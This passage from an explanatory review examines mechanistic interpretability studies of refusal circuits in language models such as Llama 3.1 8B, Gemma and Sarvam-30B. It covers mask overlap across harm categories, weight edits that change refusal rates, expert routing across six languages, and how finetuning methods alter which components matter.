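On GPT-2 small, dropping the unstable edges made the circuits much smaller. For the Mary and John task, the most accurate EAP-IG circuit had 30% of the model's edges, while the certified one had 12.9%. For the greater-than task, the sizes were 4% and 1%. All four circuits got every test prompt right, so many edges in ordinary EAP-IG circuits probably reflect the particular sample of prompts used to find them.

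A certified circuit can still mix mechanisms. If half of the prompts are about bombs and half about phishing, and each topic has its own circuit, nearly every random subset contains both topics, so the union of the two circuits is stable. The method could also discard redundant components that matter. Suppose either of two heads is enough for refusal, and the search keeps head A in half of the runs and head B in the other half. Neither head reaches 95%, so the certified circuit contains neither and can't produce the refusal. A faithfulness test would catch this, but the researcher would need another method to find the heads.

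### Five kinds of harm

The most direct evidence on refusal comes from Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They wanted to make chat models refuse more requests in a chosen category (crime, hate, health, legal advice or sexual content) by changing only the weights in a circuit for that category.

In Llama 3.1 8B, they used EAP-IG to score 126,976 units, the output channels of 31 MLP blocks. Each block has 4,096 units, the same as the width of the residual stream, so each unit seems to be one coordinate of a block's output. For each category they kept the highest-scoring 20%, or 25,395 units, which they call a mask.

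The masks for two categories had an average Jaccard index of 0.571, with a range from 0.540 (hate and legal advice) to 0.609 (health and legal advice). If two masks each contained a random share $q$ of the units, they would have $q^2$ of the units in common and $2q - q^2$ in at least one of them, so the expected index would be

$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2 - q}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ this is 0.11. Two of these masks share about 18,500 units, or 73% of each, compared with about 5,100 for two random masks. Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that refusal relies largely on one shared set of units rather than five separate mechanisms.

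But 0.11 is probably too low a baseline, because the masks concentrate in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31, which together contain 28,672 units. If 90% of each mask were in those seven layers and the units were otherwise random, the expected index would be about 0.56, almost the same as the observed value. If 70% were, it would be about 0.30. A random mask with the same number of units in each layer as the real one would therefore be a much better control.

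The comparison used to make the masks may also inflate the overlap. The researchers ran the model on each harmful prompt twice, once with the opening of a refusal added and once with the opening of a compliant answer, and took these openings from the same two lists in every category. Because the prompt was the same in both runs, the masks mostly reflect how the model responds to text like "I can't help with that", which has little to do with the kind of harm. The components that recognise a particular harm, such as bombs or hate speech, could differ completely between categories without lowering the overlap much.

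The paper gives no mask for a behaviour other than refusal, so it's also unclear how much of the overlap is specific to refusal. An index of 0.57 is close to the value for circuits from redrawn data on the same task (0.561) and to that for head-and-block circuits of unrelated tasks (0.56). Those studies used different units and models, so neither comparison is enough to tell.

### Editing one category changes the others

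The editing experiments are better evidence because they change the model's behaviour. Kasliwal and colleagues trained two copies of the model on harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and allowed only the weights in the mask to change. They then used the difference between the copies to make the original model refuse more. After an edit for crime, Llama 3.1 8B also refused more requests of other kinds on SORRY-Bench, a standard set of harmful requests:

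| Requests | Before the edit | After the edit for crime |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 88% | 98% |
| Hate | 76% | 95% |
| Health | 50% | 90% |
| Legal advice | 65% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 68% | 98% |

The edited model refused only 2.6% of a separate set of harmless prompts, up from 1.2%, so it had not learned to refuse everything. At least part of the mechanism therefore seems to be shared by several categories. The health row deserves less weight because the benchmark has only ten prompts per category (440 prompts in 44 categories).

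However, the edit can also work through units outside the circuit. As a control, the researchers edited the lowest-ranked units. In Llama 3.1 8B, editing the highest-ranked units instead gave refusal rates about 20 percentage points higher on average across the five categories. In Gemma 3 4B, the average gap was under 4 points. Gemma refused more health requests after the researchers edited the lowest-ranked units (63%) than the highest-ranked ones (52%), but it also refused more harmless prompts (26% versus 10%).

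Finetuning can evidently teach a model to refuse through many sets of weights, including ones the original model may hardly use for refusal. The transfer between categories is evidence that refusal can be shared across them, but not that the unedited model uses one circuit for all five. These results also come from a single training run per setting.

Refusals for reasons other than harm are less likely to share a circuit with refusals in these five categories. Joad and colleagues found that after the safety direction was removed, models still declined many questions that lacked necessary details or required abilities the models didn't have.

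### Six languages

Comparing refusals across languages is cleaner than comparing them across harm categories, because a translation keeps the request the same. Kompella and Mahajan used matched harmful and harmless prompts in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. They found that Sarvam-30B represents the harm direction similarly in all six languages, and they also examined which parts of the model handle harmful prompts in each one.

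Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model. In every layer but the first, it replaces the single MLP with 128 smaller networks called experts and sends each token to six of them. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts at each layer whose use correlated most strongly with whether a prompt was harmful. At layer 11 (of layers 0 to 18), the English list shared five to seven experts with each other language's list. At the last layer, it shared none, one or two. The average Jaccard index fell from 0.43 to 0.03, slightly below the 0.04 expected by chance. The overlap also rose and then fell in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

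If this pattern reflects how the model refuses, a circuit for one language would miss most of the late experts that matter for another, and a circuit for all six languages would be far larger at the end of the model than in the middle. If the other languages' lists differ from each other as much as they differ from the English one, the six lists together would contain a little over 50 of the 128 experts in the last layer.

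But these lists come from correlations, and the researchers present the divergence only as a possible reason for weaker refusals in some languages. Late layers may also use different experts for different languages regardless of the request. A classifier could identify a prompt's language from the residual stream with 96% accuracy at the last layer, compared with 40% at layer 11 (chance was 17%). Ablating the English experts and counting refusals in Tamil would be a more direct test.

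Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that a refusal direction works across languages, and Kompella and Mahajan connect their own results to this finding. Different experts could still respond to the same direction, so the number of components could grow with each language while the direction stayed the same.

### Different training, different components

Differences in training can also lead two models to refuse the same prompts for different internal reasons. In 2026, researchers used three methods to finetune the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B on the same mixture of ordinary and safety examples. The first method taught the model to imitate good answers. The second added written reasoning to those answers. The third, ORPO, also taught the model to prefer good answers to bad ones.

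In all three models, imitation and ORPO produced refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. The components involved also changed. In Llama, the largest effect after imitation came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from the last layer's MLP block, which supported refusal, and after ORPO it was spread over several MLP blocks. In Qwen, MLP blocks mattered most with every method, so architecture or pretraining also seems to affect which components matter.

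These results are preliminary. For several MLP blocks in Gemma and Qwen, the gradient-based estimate and actual patching gave conflicting results on whether the block supported or opposed refusal. The researchers also describe Qwen's circuits as dominated by MLPs in one passage and by attention heads in another. Still, the results suggest, like Huang and colleagues' training experiment, that a count of refusal components from one chat model may not apply to another, even if both have the same base model.
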